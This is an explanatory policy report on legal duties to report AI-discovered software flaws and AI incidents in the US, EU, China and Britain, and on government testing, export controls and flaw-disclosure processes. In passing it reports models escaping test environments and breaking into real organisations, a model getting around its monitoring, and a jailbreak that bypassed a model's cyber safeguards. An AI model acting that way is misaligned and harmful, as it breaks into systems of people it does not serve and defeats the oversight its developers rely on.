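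The laws require summaries of results but don't specify which figures to include. A company can comply without publishing the false alarm rates that Bruce Schneier and David Lie asked for, or how many of the flaws its model has found remain unpatched. The three states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. This ban could cover exaggeration as well as concealment, though it would be hard to prosecute a company for publishing only flattering facts.

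### The European rules for AI developers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act doesn't set a deadline in days for these developers, but the code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 does so for companies that sign it.

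| What the model contributed to | First report due after the company learns of its model's role |
|---|---|
| **Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure** | 2 days |
| **A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters** | 5 days |
| **A death** | 10 days |
| **Other serious harm** | 15 days |

A company must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused.

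The five-day category makes the code stricter about theft than the American state laws are. If the parameters of a model like Mythos were stolen, the company would have to tell the AI Office even if nobody had used them yet. The category also appears to cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, though it is less clear how the code applies to a model still in testing.

The code also requires signatories to give the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time they put the model on the European market. Signatories publish summaries of these reports and of their safety frameworks where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information or details that would weaken their safeguards if published. The AI Office therefore sees much more than the public, and must follow confidentiality rules.

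### Software makers and operators

The Cyber Resilience Act is the law that most directly requires reporting of the flaws themselves. Since 11 September 2026, companies that make software or connected devices sold in the EU have had to report any *actively exploited vulnerability*, a flaw that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has used in someone's system without permission. The company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other protective measure is available. The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines also apply to severe incidents that affect a product's security, such as a break-in that lets an attacker tamper with its updates.

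The duty covers products already on the market, which matters for power grids because operators keep equipment for decades. It does not cover medical devices, which have their own European rules, or volunteers who write open-source code non-commercially. Many of the flaws Anthropic has reported are in such code. If attackers use one of these flaws, the volunteer who wrote the code has no duty to report it, but a company that sells a product containing the code does.

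The maker must also tell affected users about the exploited flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves, whereas most of the AI laws require telling only an authority. The national response team that receives the report normally passes it to its counterparts in countries where the product is sold, but can hold it back on cybersecurity grounds, for example when a fix is nearly ready.

NIS2 applies to the organisations that use these products to provide important services, including electricity suppliers, hospitals and banks. They must report an incident if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. After the 24-hour and 72-hour reports, they must submit a final one within a month. NIS2 is a directive, so each EU country applies it through its own law, and some were late to pass one.

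The United States has planned a similar general duty since 2022, when Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). CISA, which must write the detailed rule, estimated that its 2024 draft would apply to about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). CISA missed a September 2026 target for the final version and sent it to the White House for review on 1 October. The review was still under way on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

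CIRCIA won't require anyone to report until its rule takes effect, probably in early 2027. The draft rule would cover an event only if it "actually jeopardizes" a system or the information on it, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). It would not cover an unexploited flaw. The draft also exempts most small businesses, so some of the operators that depend most on warnings from others would not have to report.

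In the United States, cleared defence contractors already have 72 hours to report cyber incidents to the Department of War, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*. The electricity industry's mandatory standards require operators of the main power grid to report a qualifying compromise within one hour of identifying it.

### China's earlier trigger

China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products, in force since September 2021, apply even when no attack has occurred. A maker that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The report covers the product, the versions affected, and the nature and effects of the flaw. The maker is also expected to repair the flaw promptly and tell users how to protect themselves.

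Researchers generally can't publish details of a flaw before the product's maker has a fix. If they think earlier publication is necessary, they have to discuss it with the maker and report to the authorities. They may not publish programs designed to exploit the flaw, or share an undisclosed flaw with anyone abroad except the product's maker.

A government that learns of a flaw this early can protect its own infrastructure before an attack. European and American authorities can do this only if somebody volunteers the information. Such a government also regularly learns of flaws that nobody has fixed. If the Chinese rules required a Western maker that also sells in China to file a report there, the first days of an embargo would be much less secret. The Chinese government might then learn of a flaw two days after an AI company reported it only to the maker, while the AI company's own government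 still knew nothing.

### Three cases in the power grid

Suppose an AI company faces one of three situations. In the first, it finds a flaw in the software that electricity companies use to control substations, and nobody has exploited it. In the second, it finds the same flaw, but attackers are already using it. In the third, it hasn't found a particular flaw, but its newest model scores high enough on hacking tests to cross a danger threshold in the company's own framework.

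| | **Unexploited flaw** | **Flaw under attack** | **Test scores cross a threshold** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI company** | No duty to report | EU code: 2 days if its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption. US states: only if the attack is a critical safety incident | Before release, confidential summaries to US states. On release, a published summary there and a report to the EU's AI Office |
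| **Software maker** | No general duty in the EU or US; two days in China | EU: 24 hours, and a warning to affected users | No duty |
| **Grid operator** | No duty | EU: 24 hours if significant. US: one hour for a reportable compromise; a public filing if listed and the incident is material | No duty |

Outside China, the reporting of unexploited flaws is governed almost entirely by voluntary norms. An AI company in the EU or the United States would follow its own disclosure policy, and the product's maker could then decide whether to warn operators before it had a patch. The Cyber Resilience Act lets anyone report such a flaw voluntarily. From December 2027, it will also require a maker that finds a flaw in a component of its own product to tell whoever maintains the component. That rule would apply to an AI company only for components of products it sells, which are a small share of what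 its models search.

The same gap applies to the weaknesses in cryptography. They had caused no known incident, and no single company had created them, so none of these laws clearly required Anthropic or OpenAI to tell anyone. The companies informed the US government anyway.

The duties overlap once attackers are using the flaw. If the maker receives reliable evidence of an attack at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, it must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If it releases a patch on 20 March, its final report is due by 3 April. A listed American electricity company that judges a break-in material on Friday 5 March has until Thursday 11 March to tell investors. An AI developer that discovered on 1 March that the attack was a critical safety incident would have until 16 March to report it under California law.

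If the AI company sees the attack first, for example in its own usage records, the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't require it to report anything, because it didn't make the product. The maker's 24-hour deadline starts when the AI company alerts it, which the AI company does voluntarily. The AI laws require a report only when the company's model played a part in serious harm, so a company that merely noticed someone else's attack would have no duty under them.

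Public disclosure of test scores is the weakest relative to what is at stake. A model that can attack substations may exist for months before release. During that time, US states receive at most confidential summaries, and electricity companies, which need time to prepare, receive nothing. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level before releasing it, but a company could wait until release to announce this.

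The three states require large developers to follow their published frameworks, which makes the promises in them legally enforceable. If a company promises in its framework to tell the public within a week of crossing a threshold, it breaks the law by staying silent. But companies write their own frameworks, so they can leave such a promise out. They can also weaken a framework later, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

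The state laws might also make voluntary reporting of unexploited flaws harder. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten state measures, four of which, including Connecticut's, were law by August. None of them created a new offence for researchers or protected good-faith research that uses a frontier model. Disclose.io, which campaigns for researchers, infers that a developer with a legal duty to reduce cyberattack risk has one more reason to refuse researchers' ambiguous requests. This is plausible, though AI companies were already refusing such requests before the laws existed. Connecticut's law does exclude authorised tests from its definition of a cyberattack.

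### Proposals for an earlier duty

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). One competing proposal, a draft that Anthropic has shared privately with members of Congress, would start reporting before any harm occurs. Outside evaluators would regularly review developers and their models, and would have to report an "imminent enumerated risk" to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. Developers would also report major safety incidents themselves (Baker Botts, 2026, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*).

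This would improve on how test scores are treated now, because someone outside the company would have to act on them. It would still do little about an unexploited flaw in grid software, unless the flaw made a catastrophe imminent. A government department would also receive the report, and electricity companies would still depend on that department to warn them. The draft would override some state laws on incident reporting, which would make compliance easier for a company now subject to several.

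The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would go further in overriding state law. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it would bar states from imposing their own requirements on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, has published an explanation under which more protective state laws could stand. If courts read the bill more broadly than she does, it could block the Illinois audits before the first one takes place.

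### The arguments over confidential reports

All three states exempt incident reports from their freedom-of-information laws. California's reporting section, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, lets the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first strongly consider any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security.

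Security is a good reason for some secrecy. A report might explain how a model got around its monitoring, or name a system that is still open to attack. Attackers would request such reports if anyone could. A collection of them is also a target, so the authorities have reason to limit the number of readers.

The other reason for confidentiality is that it encourages candour. A company that expects its report to appear in a newspaper or be quoted in a lawsuit will have lawyers remove everything the law doesn't require. The Frontier Model Forum has a similar worry about information sharing. Confidentiality should matter most for information companies volunteer, such as early suspicions and near misses.

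California's reports, however, contain little that depends on a company's willingness to be candid. Even a reluctant company must provide the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement", and whether the model was in internal use. Publishing most reports with sensitive details removed would probably help attackers very little.

Because the reports are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a company filed one or whether the authority did anything with it. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as relying on transparency to make developers safe and accountable, but the public's only regular information about incidents is an annual report of anonymised totals. The authority must omit anything from it that would compromise security or trade secrets. A report on an incident in February 2027 might not be counted until 2028. Only a few companies train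 such large models, so the totals may be too small to reveal a pattern.

Other channels partly substitute for public access. Legislators may receive the reports. Certain employees are legally protected when they report serious dangers to the attorney general or a federal authority. Members of the public can submit incident reports, so a hospital that suspects a model broke into its systems needn't wait for the developer to report it. The authority that receives these incident reports must review those from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

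A better compromise would be for the authority to publish within days that a named company had reported an incident of a certain kind, and hold back the description until the danger had passed. Google's Project Zero does much the same for flaws. Some companies would suffer bad press for incidents that turned out to be minor, but victims and the public could ask informed questions, and a company that had announced an incident without reporting it would be easy to spot. New York's office may have the power to try this, since the RAISE Act allows it to consider additional publication requirements.

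### What investors learn

Securities law can lead companies to make public admissions that no AI law requires. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must describe the material risks of its business, and investors can sue if it misleads them or leaves out something important. Anthropic had to describe its risks in the document it filed with the SEC in October 2026 for its share offering.

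In *All the security risks Anthropic is worried about before its IPO*, Johnson (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors it could be liable if people misuse its models for cyberattacks. The company expected foreign governments and other hostile groups to try harder to gain access as the models improve. It also said it might struggle to insure itself against some incidents and to meet Europe's strict deadlines for reporting breaches. It disclosed that the Federal Trade Commission had formally demanded information about the safety and security of its products.

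Anthropic acknowledged that it had gone ahead with projects despite "known limitations or gaps in our defenses", and said it might do so again. None of the state laws would have required it to publish that statement.

A hospital or electricity company can do little with the admission, however, because Johnson's account mentions no particular gap. Companies also have a reason to list every conceivable danger in such a document, since a risk they have mentioned is harder to sue over. Readers therefore can't easily tell which risks worry the security team and which ones a lawyer added. Disclosure to investors also doesn't oblige a company to slow down. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI complained that Anthropic was "moving ahead pretty much as fast as humanly possible" despite the risks it described.

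The timing of disclosure depends on when a company needs money. Anthropic made its admission while preparing to sell shares, and the information might otherwise have stayed private for years. OpenAI, which has delayed its own share sale, hasn't had to file a comparable document.

The SEC's rule on incidents applies to companies with listed shares. A company must decide without unreasonable delay whether an incident is *material*, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. If it is, the company has four business days to file a public description of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the business. The company may leave out technical details about its systems or their flaws if disclosing them would hinder the repair.

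Materiality is a poor guide to who else needs a warning. A $20 million breach could close a small hospital, but it would equal only 0.2% of annual sales for a company with $10 billion in revenue. The rule also covers only incidents that endanger the listed company's own systems or the information on them. If an AI developer's model breaks into another organization's network, as OpenAI's did at Services Australia, the four-day deadline may not apply.

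## What can governments demand, delay or keep secret?

Most legal reporting duties begin only after someone has been harmed, but governments have other ways to learn what a model can do and to influence who uses it. The US government tried two of them in June 2026. On June 2 it invited AI companies to share their strongest models with it, and on June 12 it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models.

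### The order of 2 June

The invitation is in an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, so this one doesn't bind AI companies.

President Trump gave the agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, which models qualify as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework, under which a company can do three things:

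1. Ask the government whether a model it is developing qualifies.
2. Give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. Work with the government to choose those partners.

The order's text makes the 30-day review optional, although Broadband Breakfast reported that it was required. The order also bars using its section on frontier models to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

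Suppose a company plans to give a new model to software makers and hospital suppliers on 1 March 2027. If the company takes part, the government can get the model up to 30 days earlier, on 30 January at the earliest. This early-access period ends when the partners get the model, which may be months before the public does.

Amy Robertson of MITRE told a panel the day after the signing that 30 days "may be enough to identify some of the worst problems", but she did not think it was enough for defenders to build a proper response. They need confirmed findings, a sense of which to fix first, and time to coordinate patches across many providers.

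Project Glasswing's record supports her, since most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers by late May 2026 still had no known patch in November. But repairs can continue after the 30 days, because the order doesn't limit how long trusted partners may then have the model to themselves. How agencies use their findings during the month matters more. Repairs can start up to a month earlier if agencies immediately tell the makers of flawed products, but if they keep the findings to themselves, the review only delays the partners' access.

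Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that a previous draft had a 90-day window and that an early version would have made the process mandatory. It also quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who feared that the government could use its say over partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was in such a conflict, as the defence secretary had labelled it a supply chain risk in March after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

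The agencies finished the framework by their August deadline, but *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House had still not published it on 10 September. The framework itself is unclassified, but the tests and thresholds are classified, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

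Keeping the test tasks secret is reasonable, because a developer who knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold. That doesn't justify keeping the framework's terms secret. Without the terms, outsiders can't tell what agencies may do with a model during the 30 days, or whether agencies must report the flaws they use it to find. The order lets agencies share their assessments with AI developers and researchers but doesn't mention hospitals or utilities, which may never learn that a model has crossed the threshold.

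### Testing agreements with the Commerce Department

AI companies were already giving unreleased models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian office in the Commerce Department. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in 2024 and had since renegotiated them.

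Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can measure everything the model is able to do, including what safeguards would normally block. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests through a task force, so a company that deals with a civilian office may also be showing its model to other parts of the government.

CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. That number doesn't show whether any result delayed a release or led a company to change its safeguards. The agreements give the government no general power to stop a release.

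In October, CISA, the NSA and a Commerce Department centre that appears to be CAISI under a new name published advice on running such tests safely. They urged companies to isolate their test systems better, hire outside auditors and write policies for when to shut a model down (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). This advice is voluntary too, although several companies' models had escaped from tests and broken into real organisations that summer.

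### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department has a much stronger power in export controls, which it normally uses to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers. At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was Anthropic's public model with Mythos-level abilities and added safeguards.

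The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. They could use the models only with a licence from the department, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), which cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the department did not order a general shutdown. According to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*, Anthropic chose one because it could not sort users by nationality in real time. For example, an American hospital's account shows where the hospital is but not the citizenship of the employee using it. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

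The government was worried about a jailbreak that could get around Fable 5's limits on cyber work, such as searching for flaws. Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned the government about it. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the company had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The public couldn't judge who was right, because neither side published enough about the jailbreak.

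About two weeks later, the government let roughly 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring access the next day, 19 days after the order, but did not restore Mythos 5 to everyone at once.

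Nobody has published a count of the repairs that defenders missed. AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, which would make 19 days between 9% and 16% of defenders' lead. The actual loss was probably smaller, because members could keep repairing flaws they had already found, and many had more findings than they could handle. Homeland Security News Wire also describes widespread uncertainty in the security market, which is harder to measure, and a hospital supplier has less reason to build its work around a model that it can lose on a Friday evening.

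The shutdown reportedly cut off the NSA's access to Mythos as well, according to Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's powerful AI models*. The government could have avoided much of this harm by exempting vetted defenders at the start instead of two weeks later, or by giving Anthropic a few days to check its users. If the jailbreak was as dangerous as officials believed, the government had good reason to restrict Fable 5 immediately, but less reason to do the same with Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use.

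Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote afterwards that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". That sounds like the approval process that the president disclaimed in his order of 2 June. The approval and the order are legally compatible, because the president had said only that the order's section on frontier models created no power to require approval, and export controls rest on other laws. But a company deciding whether to join the voluntary framework now knows that the same government can cut off its customers within hours.

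### When an agency may keep a flaw

A government can also keep what it learns about individual flaws secret. Intelligence agencies use zero-days to spy on foreign computers, and police sometimes use them to get into a suspect's phone. Telling the maker usually ends that use, because the maker will patch the flaw. US agencies use the *Vulnerabilities Equities Process* (VEP) to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret, where "equities" means the competing interests of different agencies.

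The White House published a charter for the process in November 2017. It names ten participants, including the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce and Energy, and the CIA. The NSA, which belongs to the Department of Defense, runs the secretariat. The process works as follows:

1. An agency that has found a flaw sends it to the secretariat and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
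2. The other agencies have five business days to agree or object.
3. If they can't settle a disagreement, a board of representatives from all the participants decides, by a vote if necessary. An agency that loses can appeal to the White House.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, an agency tells the maker, normally within seven business days. If it chooses to keep the flaw, it reconsiders the decision every year.

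The agencies weigh four kinds of considerations. The first is the risk to users, which depends on how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether a patch would reach users. The other three are the flaw's value for intelligence or policing, how keeping it secret could affect relations with industry, and how it could affect relations with other countries.

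The process covers only flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known. Under the charter, a flaw counts as publicly known once the maker is aware of it, so an AI company that tells the maker before the government keeps the flaw out of the process.

| How an agency learns of the flaw | Does the process apply? |
|---|---|
| **A company has already told the maker** | No, because the maker knows |
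| **A company tells only the government** | It can, so the agencies could decide to keep the flaw |
| **An agency finds it, for example with a model it received for testing** | Yes, unless an exception applies |

The charter also exempts flaws that researchers or incident responders intend to disclose quickly. Another exception covers agreements with private companies or foreign partners that can limit what the government may reveal. Agencies sometimes buy knowledge of a flaw from a seller who insists on secrecy. The June order lets companies attach nondisclosure terms to the models they share. A badly written term meant to protect the model could also stop an agency from telling a product's maker about a flaw found with the model.

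An AI company can avoid most of this risk by reporting to the maker first, or to the maker and the government at the same time. This would be harder with the weaknesses in cryptography, which have no single maker to tell.

### An agency that both defends and attacks

The conflict of interest is clearest at the NSA, which both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones. When a company warns the agency about an unpatched flaw, it could use that information for either purpose.

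For years the NSA kept secret a flaw in Microsoft Windows and an exploit for it called EternalBlue. Somebody stole the exploit and published it in April 2017. The next month, criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The NSA had warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, and a patch had been available for two months, but many hospitals had not installed it. If Microsoft had learned of the flaw years earlier, hospitals would have had much more time to install a patch.

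The government says it discloses flaws by default. Under the charter, agencies should put the public's security first unless there is a demonstrable, overriding interest in using a flaw. Officials have also argued that a country that gave up every exploit would lose a way to catch criminals and watch hostile states, while its adversaries kept theirs. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. That percentage does not show how serious the undisclosed flaws were, or how long the agency had used the others before disclosing them.

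In January 2020 the NSA took public credit for reporting a serious Windows flaw to Microsoft. OODA Loop's *Vulnerabilities, the Search for Buried Treasure, and the US Government* (2020) quotes a Washington Post article that called this a major shift towards security. The disclosure was a good sign, but one announced case can't show which other flaws the agency kept secret.

AI affects a government's decision about whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret in two ways. Anthropic and Project Zero report that more people are rediscovering the same flaws. If so, a secret flaw is more likely to be used against the country that keeps it. But an agency could justify keeping almost any single flaw by arguing that repairing one makes little difference when software contains thousands. That argument is much less convincing if the agency has used a model to find hundreds of flaws, because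 disclosing all of them could make a real difference.

There may also be too many flaws for a committee to review. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023. It did not say how many the government kept secret. A committee that considers each flaw separately could not handle thousands a year, so it would have to set general rules or leave more decisions to individual agencies.

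### Gold Eagle

Under the June order, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws found by AI, on 14 July. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) run it, and participation is voluntary, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

Gold Eagle checks incoming reports and removes duplicates. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE, the platform CISA uses to contact makers. Once the maker has the report, agencies can no longer send the flaw through the equities process. The risk is greatest before then, while the government knows of the flaw and the maker doesn't.

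When Gold Eagle launched, officials had not specified which agency would run it day to day or how they would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The most obvious worry for a company deciding whether to report a flaw is that the Department of War could use it for attacks, and a public rule forbidding this would answer that worry.

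A central store is also attractive to spies, as Tyler Fordham of the security company Dark Wolf pointed out in TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan*. The danger grows with the collection, and in October CISA's Jay Gazlay said Gold Eagle was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. He also said most flaws "can be safely ignored" and that he needs proof of a flaw's effect before telling anyone to act. Quickly deleting the technical details of repaired and rejected cases would leave less to steal.

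### Private warnings to infrastructure operators

A hospital is more likely to hear about a flaw from its sector's information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) than from an intelligence agency. Health care, finance, electricity and water each have an ISAC. A member that notices an attack or learns of a flaw tells the centre, which can remove the member's name and warn the other members. ISACs also pass on government warnings.

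Notices usually have a Traffic Light Protocol label, which shows how far the recipient may share them. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the labels. The examples below show what a hospital could do with a notice about its records program.

| Label | Who may see the notice | What the hospital can do |
|---|---|---|
| **Red** | Only the individuals who received it | Its security chief can prepare but can't share the notice with colleagues |
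| **Amber+Strict** | People in the organisation who need it | Its technicians can isolate the program |
| **Amber** | The same people, and clients who need it | It can also warn clinics whose records it stores |
| **Green** | The wider community, but not through public channels | It can warn other hospitals |
| **Clear** | Anyone | It can post the warning online |

The labels are a convention, not a law, so they work only if recipients respect them. A Red notice is the least likely to leak, but it may reach too few people to be useful. A hospital, for example, may need a dozen people to disconnect a records program safely.

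Companies also worry that sharing will get them sued. For companies that follow its rules, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 limits liability for sharing information about threats and defences, protects against antitrust claims when they share with one another, and exempts what they share from public records laws, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). The Act's definition of threat information includes security vulnerabilities, so a report about a flaw that a model found should usually qualify. A general warning that a new model is good at hacking fits the definition less well.

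The law also restricts what federal agencies may do with the information. Perkins Coie summarises the permitted uses as cybersecurity purposes, but the statute also allows a few others, such as preventing deaths and prosecuting certain crimes. Collecting foreign intelligence is not among them. For a company that fears its report will be turned into a weapon, this restriction may matter more than the liability protection, though outsiders would struggle to tell if an agency broke it.

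The protections may end soon, because the law now runs only until 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. It first expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it that November. It lapsed again for a few days early in 2026 before Congress renewed it retroactively. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the law to 2035, but at the beginning of November the Senate had not started debating its own version. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held up a long extension because he wants changes to protect free speech.

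If the law lapsed, sharing would still be legal, but lawyers would have to review what they now approve routinely. According to the industry groups that lobbied for the last extension, and that benefit from the law's protections, the administration itself has said that Gold Eagle depends on the law. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) gives an example of what sharing can achieve. After Chinese state hackers known as Salt Typhoon broke into American telephone networks, companies and the FBI worked together to contain them and shared what they had learned with 80 other countries. The law firm credits the act with enabling a stronger response, though some of that cooperation would probably have happened without it.

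### Britain's arrangement

In Britain, AISI, part of the science ministry, tests models that companies provide voluntarily, and the NCSC advises organisations on how to respond to the results.

The British arrangement separates testing from spying more clearly than the June order does, but the conflict of interest remains because the NCSC belongs to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. GCHQ has its own process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw, which it described publicly in 2018 and which also starts from a preference for disclosure. The head of the NCSC chairs the committee that oversees the process, which gives a defender a more prominent role than in the United States, where the NSA runs the secretariat. In both countries, the public has to trust officials about the flaws they keep secret.

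The two governments differ more in what they publish about models. AISI published detailed results for Zero Energy, while the NSA's tests and thresholds are classified. American and British hospitals can both read AISI's results.
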